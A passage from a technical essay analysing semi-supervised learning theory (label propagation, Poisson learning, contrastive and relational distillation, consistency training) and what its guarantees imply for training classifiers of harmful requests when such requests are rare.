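In the four-group example, this amplification makes the choice of labels crucial. Suppose a developer labels one harmful and one harmless request, both about locks. They differ only in intent, so only the intent pattern spreads, and every request gets the right label. If the harmless request is about medicines instead, the two also differ in topic, and the topic pattern spreads more strongly. Up to a common factor, harmful lock requests then score 0.30, harmless lock requests 0.15, harmful medicine requests −0.15 and harmless medicine requests −0.30. Positive scores mean harmful, so half of the requests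 get the wrong label. Two labels can therefore replace four, but only if both are about the same topic and intent affects similarity in the same way in both topics, as this example assumes.

Zhu and colleagues warned against "fully trust[ing]" the graph. When they used it to separate 1,100 images of the digit 1 from 1,100 of the digit 2, most scores were close to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 labelled most of the images as the digit 1. The scores still ranked the images usefully, and rescaling them to match the known proportions of the two classes raised accuracy considerably.

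This correction needs the class proportions, which are hard to estimate from a few labels. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 3,970 newsgroup posts about cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey. The correction did very well with four labels, one per class, because the classes were about equally common. It did worse with ten labels, which no longer reflected the true proportions, and recovered with many more. Harmful requests make up an unknown share of traffic, so a developer would face the same difficulty. The newsgroup test was also favourable because its classes were topics.

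### Why propagation fails with very few labels

More unlabelled data can make label propagation worse. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou kept the number of labels fixed and let the number of unlabelled points grow without limit. In two or more dimensions, the solution from Zhu and colleagues' method then becomes flat almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each labelled point.

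This happens because narrow spikes add almost nothing to the penalty. The method minimises the sum of w_ij (f_i − f_j)², which for dense data amounts to penalising the squared slope of the score. A spike of radius r has a squared slope of about 1/r² and fills a volume proportional to r^d in d dimensions, so its total penalty is proportional to r^(d−2). In ten dimensions, halving the radius divides the penalty by 256. Two dimensions need a differently shaped spike, but its penalty also shrinks to zero. A flat score with spikes at the labelled points can therefore fit every label with almost no penalty while containing almost no information about the unlabelled points.

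Nadler and colleagues showed this with 3,000 points drawn from two bell curves, one per class, with centres four standard deviations apart. Two points in each class were labelled. With a threshold midway between the two label values, the exact solution misclassified 45% of points. A better threshold gave sensible results, but it is hard to choose one without knowing the class sizes.

Random walks give another explanation. With few labels among many points, a walk takes so long to reach a labelled point that its starting place no longer affects where it ends up. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) showed that the flat value is the average of the labels, weighted by the degrees of the labelled points, so almost every point is assigned to the class with the best-connected labelled examples. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, label propagation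 with one label per class was 16% accurate. Subtracting the flat value before choosing a class raised accuracy to 85.9%, so the spikes had kept most of the useful information.

Poisson learning builds this correction into the method. Walks start from the labelled points instead of the unlabelled ones, and each visit to a point adds the label of the walk's starting point, minus the average label. Early visits are mostly close to the start and do say something about the neighbourhood. Late visits are spread over the whole graph, and their contributions cancel. In symbols, the scores u solve

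d_i u_i − Σ_j w_ij u_j = y_i − ȳ at labelled points, and 0 elsewhere

where y_i is the label and ȳ is the average label. Calder and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of images, averaging accuracy over 100 random choices of labels.

| Images | Propagation, 1 label per class | Poisson, 1 label per class | Propagation, 5 labels per class | Poisson, 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
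| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16.1% | 90.2% | 69.5% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 18.4% | 60.8% | 57.9% | 72.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 14.1% | 53.8% |

Poisson learning fixes the algorithm, but its accuracy still depends on the graph. With five labels per class, accuracy ranges from 95.3% on digits to 53.8% on photographs, probably because neighbouring photographs in the graph belong to the same class less often. Adding labels does not quickly make up for a poor graph. Ordinary propagation reaches about 95% on digits with 16 labels per class, but only 66.6% on photographs with 160 per class. In the four-group example, Poisson learning makes the same mistakes as Zhou and colleagues' method when the two labels differ in topic.

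Fitting the labels with only the first few eigenvectors, a method due to Belkin and Niyogi, also avoids the spikes. Nadler and colleagues showed that this method converges to a sensible limit as the amount of unlabelled data grows. It works best when each class consists of dense clusters, because the leading eigenvectors are then nearly constant on each cluster. When they spread points evenly through a box, leaving no clusters, the method's accuracy varied greatly across three kinds of flat boundary. It was most accurate when the boundary cut straight across the longest side, which the leading eigenvectors can represent easily, and less accurate when the boundary was diagonal. A rule that is simple to describe can still be hard to learn from a graph if it does not match the leading eigenvectors.

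### Where a neural teacher's graph comes from

For many neural embedding models, the similarity graph comes from contrastive training, which pulls together the embeddings of paired items and pushes apart those of random items. For images, a pair is usually two altered versions of one picture, such as two crops or a crop and a recoloured copy.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proved that one form of this training amounts to spectral clustering. The nodes of their graph are all the altered versions that could arise. The weight w_xx' between versions x and x' is the probability that training draws them as a pair, and the degree w_x is the probability of drawing x at all. If f(x) is the embedding of x, training minimises

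−2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) over pairs + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))² over random items

Here x⁺ is the partner of x, and x⁻ is an independently drawn item. To see the connection, ask how well the embeddings reproduce the normalised weight matrix, by adding up the squared differences

(w_xx' / √(w_x w_x') − √(w_x w_x') f(x)·f(x'))²

over all x and x'. Expanding the square gives three terms. The first does not depend on f. The second is −2 w_xx' f(x)·f(x'), which adds up to the average over pairs, and the third is w_x w_x' (f(x)·f(x'))², which adds up to the average over random items. Training therefore finds the best approximation to the normalised weight matrix that the embedding's dimension allows. A classical theorem says that this approximation uses the leading eigenvectors. The network may mix and rescale them, but that makes no difference to what a linear classifier can do with the embeddings.

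HaoChen and colleagues analyse the graph of every altered picture that training could sample, though the model never builds this graph. A graph of the training set alone would have hardly any edges, because two training pictures almost never produce the same altered version. The analysis therefore relies on the network to generalise from the training set to the full graph.

A class may consist of several clusters, as "dog" consists of many breeds, but the embedding then needs more dimensions. The guarantee requires more than twice as many dimensions as clusters, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. In the four-group example, a two-dimensional embedding would keep only the constant and topic patterns. Harmful and harmless requests about locks would then get identical embeddings, and no classifier could separate them, however many labels it was trained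 on. A third dimension would add the intent pattern, and a linear classifier could then separate them perfectly.

In *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the account to InfoNCE, the more common contrastive loss, and to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. Their equivalence is looser because they count any method as spectral clustering if it minimises the same sum of weighted squared distances plus a term that keeps the embeddings apart. In both accounts, the graph depends on which items are paired in training.

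For a text model, the groups therefore depend on how the training pairs are chosen. If training pairs questions with passages that answer them, a burglar's question and a locksmith's may well be paired with the same passage. This creates strong edges between questions on the same topic, but none that depend on intent. Pairing requests that have the same verdict under the policy would produce a graph that follows the policy, but it would require labels the developer lacks. Neither theorem covers a language model trained only to predict the next word.

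With enough dimensions, the dot product of two embeddings trained with HaoChen and colleagues' method approaches w_xx' / (w_x w_x'), the ratio of how often the two items form a pair to how often they would by chance. If each item has a probability of 0.001 and they form a pair with probability 0.00001, the ratio is 10. In *Cluster-aware Semi-supervised Learning*, Dong, Lei and colleagues (2023) assume a teacher whose similarities equal this ratio and study what a student learns by matching them.

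## The theorem that links relational distillation to spectral clustering

Spectral clustering needs the whole similarity graph, which is too large to write down for every possible request. Dong and colleagues proved that a student can learn the same groups by copying the teacher's similarities on sampled pairs, and that the number of labels needed to name the groups grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes. They assume that the teacher's groups match the true classes, so their theorems cannot show that a given teacher's groups fit a given policy.

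### Why copying similarities amounts to spectral clustering

The student turns each input x into a list of K numbers, f(x), where K is the number of classes, and predicts the class with the largest number. If k(x, x') is the teacher's similarity for a pair, training minimises

R(f) = average of (k(x, x') − f(x)·f(x'))² over random pairs

Dong and colleagues assume that k(x, x') equals the ratio w_xx' / (w_x w_x'), where w_x is both the degree of x and the probability of drawing it. Random sampling then draws the pair x and x' with probability w_x w_x', and multiplying the squared difference by this probability turns it into

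(w_xx' / √(w_x w_x') − √(w_x w_x') f(x)·f(x'))²

This is the same expression that HaoChen and colleagues used for contrastive training. The best student is again a rank-K approximation of the normalised weight matrix S that keeps only the K leading eigenvectors. But here the nodes are the original inputs, and the teacher supplies the similarities directly.

In the four-group example, with harmful and harmless requests about locks and medicines, even the best student with two outputs (K = 2) loses the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The teacher's similarity between a harmful lock request and another request is 1.26 if the other is also a harmful lock request, 1.11 if it is a harmless lock request, 0.89 if it is a harmful medicine request and 0.74 if it is a harmless medicine request. The student gives 1.19 for any two requests on the same topic and 0.81 for any two on different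 topics, which are the teacher's values averaged over intent.

### What the theorem assumes

From here on, λ_i is the i-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, not an eigenvalue of S. Dong and colleagues make two assumptions about the teacher's graph and two about the student.

Their main assumption is that few edges join different classes. They measure this with the between-class share,

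α = (weight of edges between different true classes) / (2 × total weight)

where both sums count each pair in both orders. In the four-group example, a request has a total similarity of 5.4 to the four groups, and 2.5 of this is to the two groups with the opposite verdict. That is 46%, so α is 0.23, although the theorem is meant for values far below 1. A small α means that the teacher already separates the true classes. This is the cluster assumption in terms of a graph, and nothing in the proof derives it.

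The theorem also requires λ_(K+1) to be above zero, which means the graph has at most K disconnected parts. If it had more, the student would have too few outputs to represent them all and could lose the boundary between the true classes. The guarantee is strong only if λ_(K+1) is well above zero, so that no other way of dividing the graph cuts nearly as little edge weight as the true one.

This condition is hard to meet when a policy has only two verdicts. Fraud, weapons and self-harm requests may form separate groups, and so may many kinds of harmless request. If the teacher separated all these groups perfectly, α would be 0, but with K = 2 the third eigenvalue would also be 0 and the theorem would not apply. A developer could set K to the number of groups and treat each group as a class, but would then need more labels. HaoChen and colleagues avoid the problem by using more outputs than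 classes, with a linear classifier on top.

The assumptions about the student concern the input on which it is most confident for each class. This is the input with the highest output for that class, excluding any input whose true class is in the minority in its predicted group. The student must predict a different class for each of these K inputs, and their outputs must not be redundant. β limits the size of these outputs by bounding the largest singular value of the K × K matrix they form. γ is the minimum margin by which the output for a class on its confident input must exceed the output for that same class on any minority input that the student places in a different class. If the student always outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, β and γ are both 1.

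### The bound on clustering error

Under these assumptions, the clustering error μ satisfies

μ ≤ 2 · max(β²/γ², 1) · α / λ_(K+1)

Here μ is the error rate of the worst student that minimises the loss, measured as the share of inputs whose true class differs from the majority class of their predicted group. If α is 0.01 and β equals γ, the formula allows an error of 4% when λ_(K+1) is 0.5 and 40% when λ_(K+1) is 0.05.

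The proof represents each true class as a vector over all inputs, with entry √w_x for each member x and 0 for everything else. The student can express only combinations of the K leading eigenvectors, so it cannot express any part of a class vector that lies in the other eigenvectors. Those eigenvectors have Laplacian eigenvalues of at least λ_(K+1), so the larger this part is, the more edge weight must connect different classes. The part is therefore at most the between-class weight divided by λ_(K+1). The margin then limits how many inputs can end up in the wrong group as a result.

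In the four-group example λ₃ is 0.93, so even in the best case, where β is no larger than γ, the formula gives an error bound of 2 × 0.23 / 0.93, or 50%. Random guessing between two equally common classes has the same error rate. So does the student's clustering, because each topic group is half harmful. If the policy instead banned all requests about locks and allowed all requests about medicines, the same student would make no mistakes, but the bound would still be 44%. The bound barely changes between the two policies because every pair of requests has a similarity of at least 1, whatever their topic or intent, which inflates α in both cases.

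The constant in the formula also appears to be too small. One step of the proof sets the total between-class weight to α, but the definition above makes it 2α. In the four-group example, the unreachable part of the class patterns is 0.5, which matches 2α/λ₃ (0.46/0.93), while α/λ₃ is only 0.25. Correcting this doubles the bound, so it would allow 100% error for the intent-based policy.

The step that uses the margin also has a gap. Dong and colleagues fit the true classes using only the K most confident inputs, and argue that the squared error of this fit is at most twice that of the best possible fit. This bound can fail when a confident input is an outlier. If the student's output is 10 on that input and 1 on the rest of its class, the fit predicts 0.1 for the rest, while the best fit would predict nearly 1. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than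 for calculating its size.

Dong and colleagues expect α to be large for features with many more dimensions than there are classes, and say that such features need separate analysis. These include general-purpose text embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

### Why spectral clustering alone can fail

Even with a perfect teacher, minimising the relational loss may not produce usable predictions. The loss depends on the student's outputs only through their dot products, which don't change when all the outputs are rotated together.

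Dong and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and no edges between them, so α is 0. One student that minimises the loss outputs (1.41, 0) for the first class and (0, 1.41) for the second, and classifies every input correctly. Another outputs (1, 1) for the first class and (−1, 1) for the second. Its dot products are the same, 2 within a class and 0 between classes, but its two outputs for the first class are tied. If it breaks ties at random, it puts half of the first class, a quarter of all inputs, in the wrong group.

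In this example, an ordinary classification loss on one labelled input per class is enough to rule out the bad rotation. Response distillation or consistency training can also rule it out. The theorem excludes such failures through its margin assumption, so a developer who relies on the theorem needs some extra training signal to make that assumption true.

### The cost in unlabelled data

In practice the student sees N unlabelled inputs, which form N/2 independent pairs. Its loss on the whole population then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by an amount Δ that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, is at most

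16 √(2B_f) (B_f + B_k) C_N + 2 (B_f + B_k)² √(log(4/δ)/N)

B_f limits the squared length of the student's outputs and B_k limits the teacher's similarities. C_N is the Rademacher complexity of the student, which measures how well a network of its kind could fit random signs on N/2 inputs. For a neural network with bounded weights, C_N shrinks as 1/√N, so halving Δ takes about four times as much data.

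This is a large improvement on the guarantee by Singh and colleagues, which requires an amount of unlabelled data that grows exponentially with the input dimension. The improvement comes from training a network of limited complexity instead of estimating the density everywhere.

The constants are still large. The theorem limits the extra clustering error only if Δ is below (1 − λ_K)², which is 0.034 in the four-group example. With δ = 0.05, the second term of the formula alone stays above this limit until N reaches about 530,000, even with only four kinds of request. A real student would probably learn this graph from far fewer inputs.

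### The cost in labels

Once the student is restricted to functions with clustering error at most μ, training on n random labels gives an excess error of at most

4 √(2K log(2n)/n + 2μ) + √(2 log(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The labels must include at least one from every class, which is a demanding condition when one class is rare.

The formula comes from counting how many patterns of right and wrong answers the allowed students could produce on the n labelled inputs. Unrestricted students could produce up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the labels would then give little information about other inputs. When clustering error is low, the expected number of patterns is at most (2n)^K · e^(nμ). Taking the logarithm, multiplying by 2 and dividing by n gives the expression under the first square root. For a fixed error, the number of labels needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to K.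 No method can do much better, since every class needs at least one label.

For two classes and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following limits on excess error.

| Random labels | No clustering error | Clustering error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.57 |

An error limit above 1 is uninformative, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Even with perfect clusters, it takes about 425,000 labels to guarantee an excess error below 5%. If 1% of inputs are in the wrong group, the limit stays at 57% or higher regardless of the number of labels. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed scales with the number of classes, but its numbers don't predict how accurate a real classifier will be.

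Rigollet's formula for known clusters is far tighter. For two pure clusters of equal size, it bounds the excess error after 200 labels at less than one in ten billion. Rigollet fixes the clusters before any labels arrive, so the labels are needed only to name each cluster. Dong and colleagues use the labels to choose among students that may group the inputs differently, and their counting method allows for far more possible errors. A developer who fixes the student's groups first and then labels a few examples from each is closer to Rigollet's case.

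### Consistency training as a local alternative

Consistency training also learns groups from unlabelled data, but it needs no teacher. It trains a model to give the same answer for an input and for altered versions of it. The best-known method is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) developed for images. For each unlabelled image, it works as follows.

1. It makes a weakly altered copy, flipped or slightly shifted, and computes the model's prediction for it.
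2. It keeps the predicted class as an artificial label only if the model gives that class a probability of at least 0.95.
3. It makes a strongly distorted copy of the same image and trains the model to predict the artificial label for it.

At the same time, the model trains on the labelled images in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, Sohn and colleagues reached 88.6% accuracy with 40 labels and 94.9% with 250. Ordinary pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own confident predictions without distorting the images, reached about 50% with 250 labels.

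Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) developed the theory behind this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two inputs neighbours if some altered version of one is also an altered version of the other. A class has expansion c, where c is greater than 1, if every set containing up to half of the class, together with its neighbours, covers at least c times as much of the class as the set alone. They also assume that altering an input almost never changes its class.

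Suppose that c is 1.5 and a model gives the wrong answer on 10% of a class. The neighbourhood of these mistakes covers at least 15% of the class, so inputs making up at least 5% of it are classified correctly but have a misclassified neighbour. Each of them shares an altered version with that neighbour, and the model cannot agree with both, so it must change its answer between an input and an altered version of it. A model that rarely does so can therefore make few mistakes of this kind. In Dong and colleagues' version of the theorem, if ν is the share of inputs on which some alteration changes the model's answer, then

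μ ≤ max(2/(c − 1), 2) · ν

With c = 1.5 and ν = 1%, the clustering error is at most 4%. If c falls to 1.1, the error could reach 20%, because misclustered examples can then form a nearly isolated group with few correctly clustered neighbours.

Expansion can also correct wrong labels, because correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the mislabelled inputs and override them. Wei and colleagues consider a student that trains on another model's imperfect labels while keeping its predictions the same when inputs are altered. If c is 6, alterations never move an input into another class, and 15% of the labels in each class are wrong, the best student is wrong on at most 6% of inputs.

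Dong and colleagues describe relational distillation as global and consistency training as local. Relational distillation uses similarities between any two inputs, so it can connect parts of a class that no alteration links. Consistency training works through overlapping neighbourhoods and helps provide the margin that relational distillation lacks on its own. Relational distillation depends on the teacher's similarities reflecting the classes, while consistency training depends on alterations that don't change an input's class.

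Altering a request may change whether it is harmful, even if the topic stays the same. In a question about opening a lock, changing "my flat" to "my neighbour's flat" adds one word and may make a harmless request harmful. Stronger alterations increase expansion but are more likely to change a request from harmless to harmful or the reverse.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the theory more applicable to text. An input's neighbours can be fluent paraphrases of it, and the student has to give the same answer to the input and most of its neighbours, whereas Wei and colleagues count an input as inconsistent if even one alteration changes the answer. Lang and colleagues also proved that a finite sample is enough to test for expansion, so a developer could check for it, though their own tests are limited in scope.

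Their main example is a crude teacher that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more. A linear probe on sentence embeddings does better than the rule on the documents the rule labels, and reasonably well on the others. Similar documents already have similar embeddings, so the probe cannot easily copy the rule's mistakes. This only works if the mislabelled documents have correctly labelled neighbours. If a teacher wrongly allowed a whole isolated group of harmful requests, there would be no nearby examples to correct the mistake.

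None of these bounds explains how training finds a good student. In *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier theories, including Rigollet's, for treating the model as a black box. They analyse a small three-layer image network instead. In their setting, each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it, as wheels or headlights can identify a car. Some images show only one. Supervised training may learn only one feature, and can then be wrong on up to half of these single-feature images. FixMatch learns both, because its distortions sometimes hide the feature the network already relies on. The same criticism applies to Dong and colleagues' theorems, which describe students that minimise the loss but don't show that training will find one.

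### The image experiments

Dong and colleagues tested relational distillation by adding it to FixMatch. On CIFAR-10 they used 40 labels, four per class, and up to 50,000 unlabelled images. The table shows accuracy with the strongest distortions, averaged over three runs.

| Unlabelled images | FixMatch | FixMatch with relational distillation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 89.5% | 89.9% | 0.4 |
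| 40,000 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 2.6 |
| 25,000 | 81.7% | 87.1% | 5.3 |

Relational distillation helped more when unlabelled images were scarce. With all 50,000, the gain was much smaller than the variation between FixMatch's runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The gain was also larger when the distortions were weaker. With 50,000 images and the weakest distortions, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.6%. Both results fit the idea that a teacher's similarities can make up for neighbourhoods that are too small to connect a class.

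But the teacher in these tests had been trained on the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, including those the student treated as unlabelled. Its similarities reflected those labels, which is why its groups matched the true classes. The equivalent for harmful requests would be a teacher already trained on a large dataset labelled under the same policy, and a developer who had one could use it to classify requests directly.

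The tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, are more relevant because the teacher had learned without labels from a different collection of photographs, ImageNet. With 400 labels and 25,000 unlabelled images, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9% with the strongest distortions and from 33.6% to 35.7% with the weakest. In the other settings, most gains were between one and three points, and they were no larger when there were fewer unlabelled images. So a teacher that has never seen the labels can help, but much less than one that has. Training on photographs tends to separate kinds of object anyway, and a text model's groups may not match a policy's verdicts as well.

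Several details of the setup limit what we can conclude from the results about few-label training. For each run, Dong and colleagues report the best of 128 accuracy measurements on the test set, which inflates the reported accuracy of both methods. They did not test relational distillation without FixMatch, or compare it with response distillation from the same teacher. In the main tests, they also drew equal numbers of labels from each true class, which requires knowing the labels in advance.

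In other tests on CIFAR-10, they used the teacher's similarities to choose 40 representative images to label, spread across the teacher's groups. Compared with labeling an even sample of the true classes, this lowered FixMatch's accuracy in eight of nine settings and the combined method's in six of nine. Relational distillation offset some of this loss. In the worst case, FixMatch alone fell from 83.7% to 70.7%, while the combined method fell only from 86.7% to 85.1%.

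The experiments do not test the bound on clustering error either. Their measure of similarity is 1 plus the cosine between the teacher's features for two images, so even unrelated images have a similarity of about 1. An ideal teacher for ten equally common classes would produce features that point in the same direction within a class and at right angles between classes. Similarities would then be 2 within a class and 1 between classes, so 9/11 of all similarity would be between classes and α would be 0.41. The bound, as Dong and colleagues state it, allows 82% error even for this teacher, so it guarantees almost nothing under conditions in which the method evidently works.

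### Are relations the right thing to copy?

The theorem compares relational distillation with spectral clustering. It does not show that relational distillation beats other ways of learning from a teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, describes relational methods as often more robust when the teacher and student have different architectures, but says they work only if the relations carry information that transfers rather than quirks of one teacher. To train a harmful-request classifier, the relations must also fit the policy, because a grouping by topic may transfer well between models and still be the wrong grouping.

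A student can sometimes improve on its teacher by leaving things out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student trained on a weak teacher's outputs can filter out some of the teacher's noise. Keeping only K eigenvectors also filters information, but whether this helps depends on what it removes, and in the four-group example it removes the information about intent.

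*Exploring Feature-based Knowledge Distillation for Recommender System* (2024) proves that the relational loss splits into separate parts for different frequency bands, where low frequencies are patterns that vary slowly across the data and high frequencies are finer distinctions. In its recommendation experiments, a relational method performed about as well as one that copied the teacher's internal features, and both did worse than response distillation.

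## What the guarantee says when harmful requests are rare

Dong and colleagues' bound limits the share of all requests that end up in the wrong group. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a student can misplace every harmful request and still have an error of only 0.1%. The bound is therefore useful only if it is well below the share of requests that are harmful.

### How rare harmful requests are

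AI companies seldom publish how common harmful requests are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the nearest figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During December 2025, they ran a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low-compute first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

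A flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed requests. If the system made no false alarms but caught only half of the harmful requests, prevalence would be 0.1%. If it caught every harmful request but half of its flags were false alarms, prevalence would be 0.025%. The flag rate also depends heavily on the classifier. Three other systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, and an earlier published version had flagged 0.38%.

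OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of conversation are. Most of these conversations involve people in distress, so the estimates show how rare a sensitive category can be but don't measure how often users break a policy.

| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
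| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

OpenAI defined each category in a detailed guide and estimated how often it occurs in live traffic. OpenAI warns that these events are so rare that small changes in method can shift the results significantly. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a test that catches every case and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people produces about 100 false alarms for each true case.

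Offensive ads are similarly rare. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google filter that removes about 1 in 10,000 ads because they are offensive in response to the search that triggered them. Earlier filters and manual reviews have already removed the obvious cases, so the rate before any filtering must be higher.

Other published numbers don't measure how common harmful requests are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* describes estimating how often the model's answers contain forbidden content, which depends on the model as well as on the requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, which is a count rather than a rate. Independent datasets are too small to provide a reliable estimate. MIT Media Lab's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes a collection of 85,633 exchanges from seven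 datasets, which would contain only about 43 harmful requests at a prevalence of 0.05%.

A prevalence of 0.1% is therefore a plausible round figure for one area of harm. The prevalence would be higher for a policy that covers many areas.

### Why α is small for any teacher

Dong and colleagues discuss rare classes when they count labels, but not when they assume that the between-class share α is small. But their definitions determine how large α can be. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, uses two classes, harmful and harmless, and p is the prevalence of harmful requests.

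1. The graph's weights add up to 1, and each request's degree equals its probability. The degrees of the harmful requests therefore add up to p.
2. Let r be the share of this total that goes to harmless requests. The weight between the two classes, counting each pair once, is then rp.
3. The definition of α counts each pair in both orders and then divides by 2, so α = rp.
4. Since r is at most 1, α is at most p.

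If p is 0.1%, α cannot exceed 0.001, however bad the teacher is. A teacher that gives every pair the same similarity has an r of 99.9% and an α of 0.000999. The assumption that α is far below 1 therefore holds even for a teacher whose similarities contain no information about harm, so r is the informative quantity.

The two-class case also confirms that the published bound is too small by a factor of two. The edges leaving the two classes have a total weight of 2rp, which equals 2α, but Dong and colleagues' Lemma C.2 gives α.

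### A bound twelve times the size of the harmful class

Suppose that p is 0.1%, r is 30% and λ₃ is 0.05, and that the student's margin is good enough for the factor max(β²/γ², 1) to equal 1. Then α is 0.0003 and the published bound is

2 × 0.0003 / 0.05 = 1.2%

The error bound is twelve times the size of the whole harmful class, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Including the missing factor of two raises the bound to 2.4%.

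Dividing the published bound by p gives 2r/λ₃, so prevalence cancels out. The bound rules out missing the whole harmful class only if it is below p, which requires r to be less than λ₃/2, or less than λ₃/4 with the correction. Since λ₃ cannot exceed 1 in Dong and colleagues' setting, the corrected bound cannot rule this out on any graph when r is 30%.

Rarity also makes a low r hard to achieve, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Even if a harmful request has little similarity to each harmless one, its total similarity to all of them can be large. The table shows how many times more similar two harmful requests must be, on average, than a harmful request and a harmless one.

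| r | Similarity ratio needed | Published bound, with λ₃ = 0.05 | Bound as a multiple of the harmful class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 4.0% | 40 |
| 30% | 2,331 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 2.5% | 38,961 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.25% | 398,601 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Dong and colleagues used 1 plus the cosine as the similarity in their experiments, which gives ratios far from these. If two harmful requests score the maximum of 2 and a harmful request paired with a harmless one scores 1, the ratio is 2 and r is 99.8%.

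Training on such a teacher's similarities also barely penalizes the student for failing to learn the harmful group. Only one random pair in a million contains two harmful requests. Suppose all the other pairs have a similarity of 1 and the student outputs 1 for every pair. Its average squared error is then one in a million. The error would be 2,500 times as large if the student ignored a harmless topic that makes up 5% of traffic and whose requests are as similar to each other as the harmful ones are.

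The theorem's ideal teacher compensates for the rarity of harmful requests by giving each pair of them a similarity of 1/p, or 1,000. But the theorem for finite samples depends on the square of the largest similarity. With a similarity of 1,000, its condition fails with fewer than about 280 trillion unlabelled requests, even if the classes are perfectly separate. This is a worst-case figure, and a real student could need far fewer. It would still need pairs of harmful requests to train on, and drawing pairs at random yields one for every two million requests.

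### Why many topics make λ₃ small

With two verdicts, λ₃ is large only if no other split of the traffic is nearly as natural as harmful against harmless. But ordinary traffic also divides into many topics, which can make λ₃ small. Suppose, as a simple model, that traffic consists of twenty equally common topics, and each request has 5% of its total similarity with requests on other topics, spread evenly. The eigenvalues λ₂ to λ₂₀ then all equal 0.05 × 20/19, or about 0.053, close to the value in the worked example. A teacher that is better at recognising topics can have a weaker guarantee for classifying harm. If only 1% of similarity crosses between topics, λ₃ falls to about 0.011 and, with r still at 30%, the published bound rises from about 1.1% to 5.7%.

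The small λ₃ reflects a real problem for a student with two outputs. When r is 30%, the split between harmful and harmless requests has a normalised cut of about 0.30. Each of the nineteen topic patterns has a normalised cut of only 0.053, so the student keeps one of them instead of the harmful/harmless split.

### What the margin condition assumes

A student that puts every request in one group has a clustering error equal to the prevalence of harmful requests, p. A student that splits traffic by topic has the same error, as long as both groups are mostly harmless. At a prevalence of 0.1%, either student is 99.9% accurate by this measure but has a recall of zero.

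Dong and colleagues state their margin condition only for students that misplace at most half of each true class, and then assume that training produces students that satisfy the condition. These assumptions exclude a student that misses every harmful request, because it misplaces the entire harmful class.

The margin alone would not rule out such a student. Suppose one output is 1 for requests about locks, the other is 1 for requests about medicines, and most requests about either topic are harmless. The student's most confident input for each output can then be a harmless request. In that case its margin is perfect (β = γ = 1), although it misses every harmful request.

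The missing requirement has to come from labels or other training, because the teacher's graph cannot supply it. One label per class was enough in Dong and colleagues' example, but its two classes were equally common. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, finding one harmful example takes 1,000 random labels on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 2,995. If the student's outputs no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, labels cannot restore that distinction.

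The theorem on labels has the same weakness as the bound on clustering error. Its limit on excess error falls below 0.1% only if clustering error is below about one in 32 million and the developer has more than a billion labels. A limit above 0.1% does not rule out a classifier that allows every request.

### Remedies and what they cost

The usefulness of each remedy depends on whether harmful requests form their own clusters or are scattered among harmless requests on the same topics. Dong and colleagues propose labelling by cluster, but they do not test it on scattered requests. The other calculations here also go beyond their paper.

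One remedy is to use many small clusters. In the twenty-topic model, a student with 21 outputs could represent the topics and one harmful cluster. But if each of these becomes a class in the theorem, the 5% of similarity that crosses between topics counts towards α and raises it to about 0.025. Since no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the published bound is at least 5%, or fifty times the size of the harmful class. The student may do better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

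Small clusters also need more labels. Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful request, each making up 0.01% of traffic. If clusters are equal in size, isolating one kind takes 10,000 clusters, each needing at least one label. If the harmful requests are instead spread evenly across clusters, each cluster is 0.1% harmful and its majority label is "harmless". Smaller clusters then help only if they are small enough to contain little more than rewordings of a single request.

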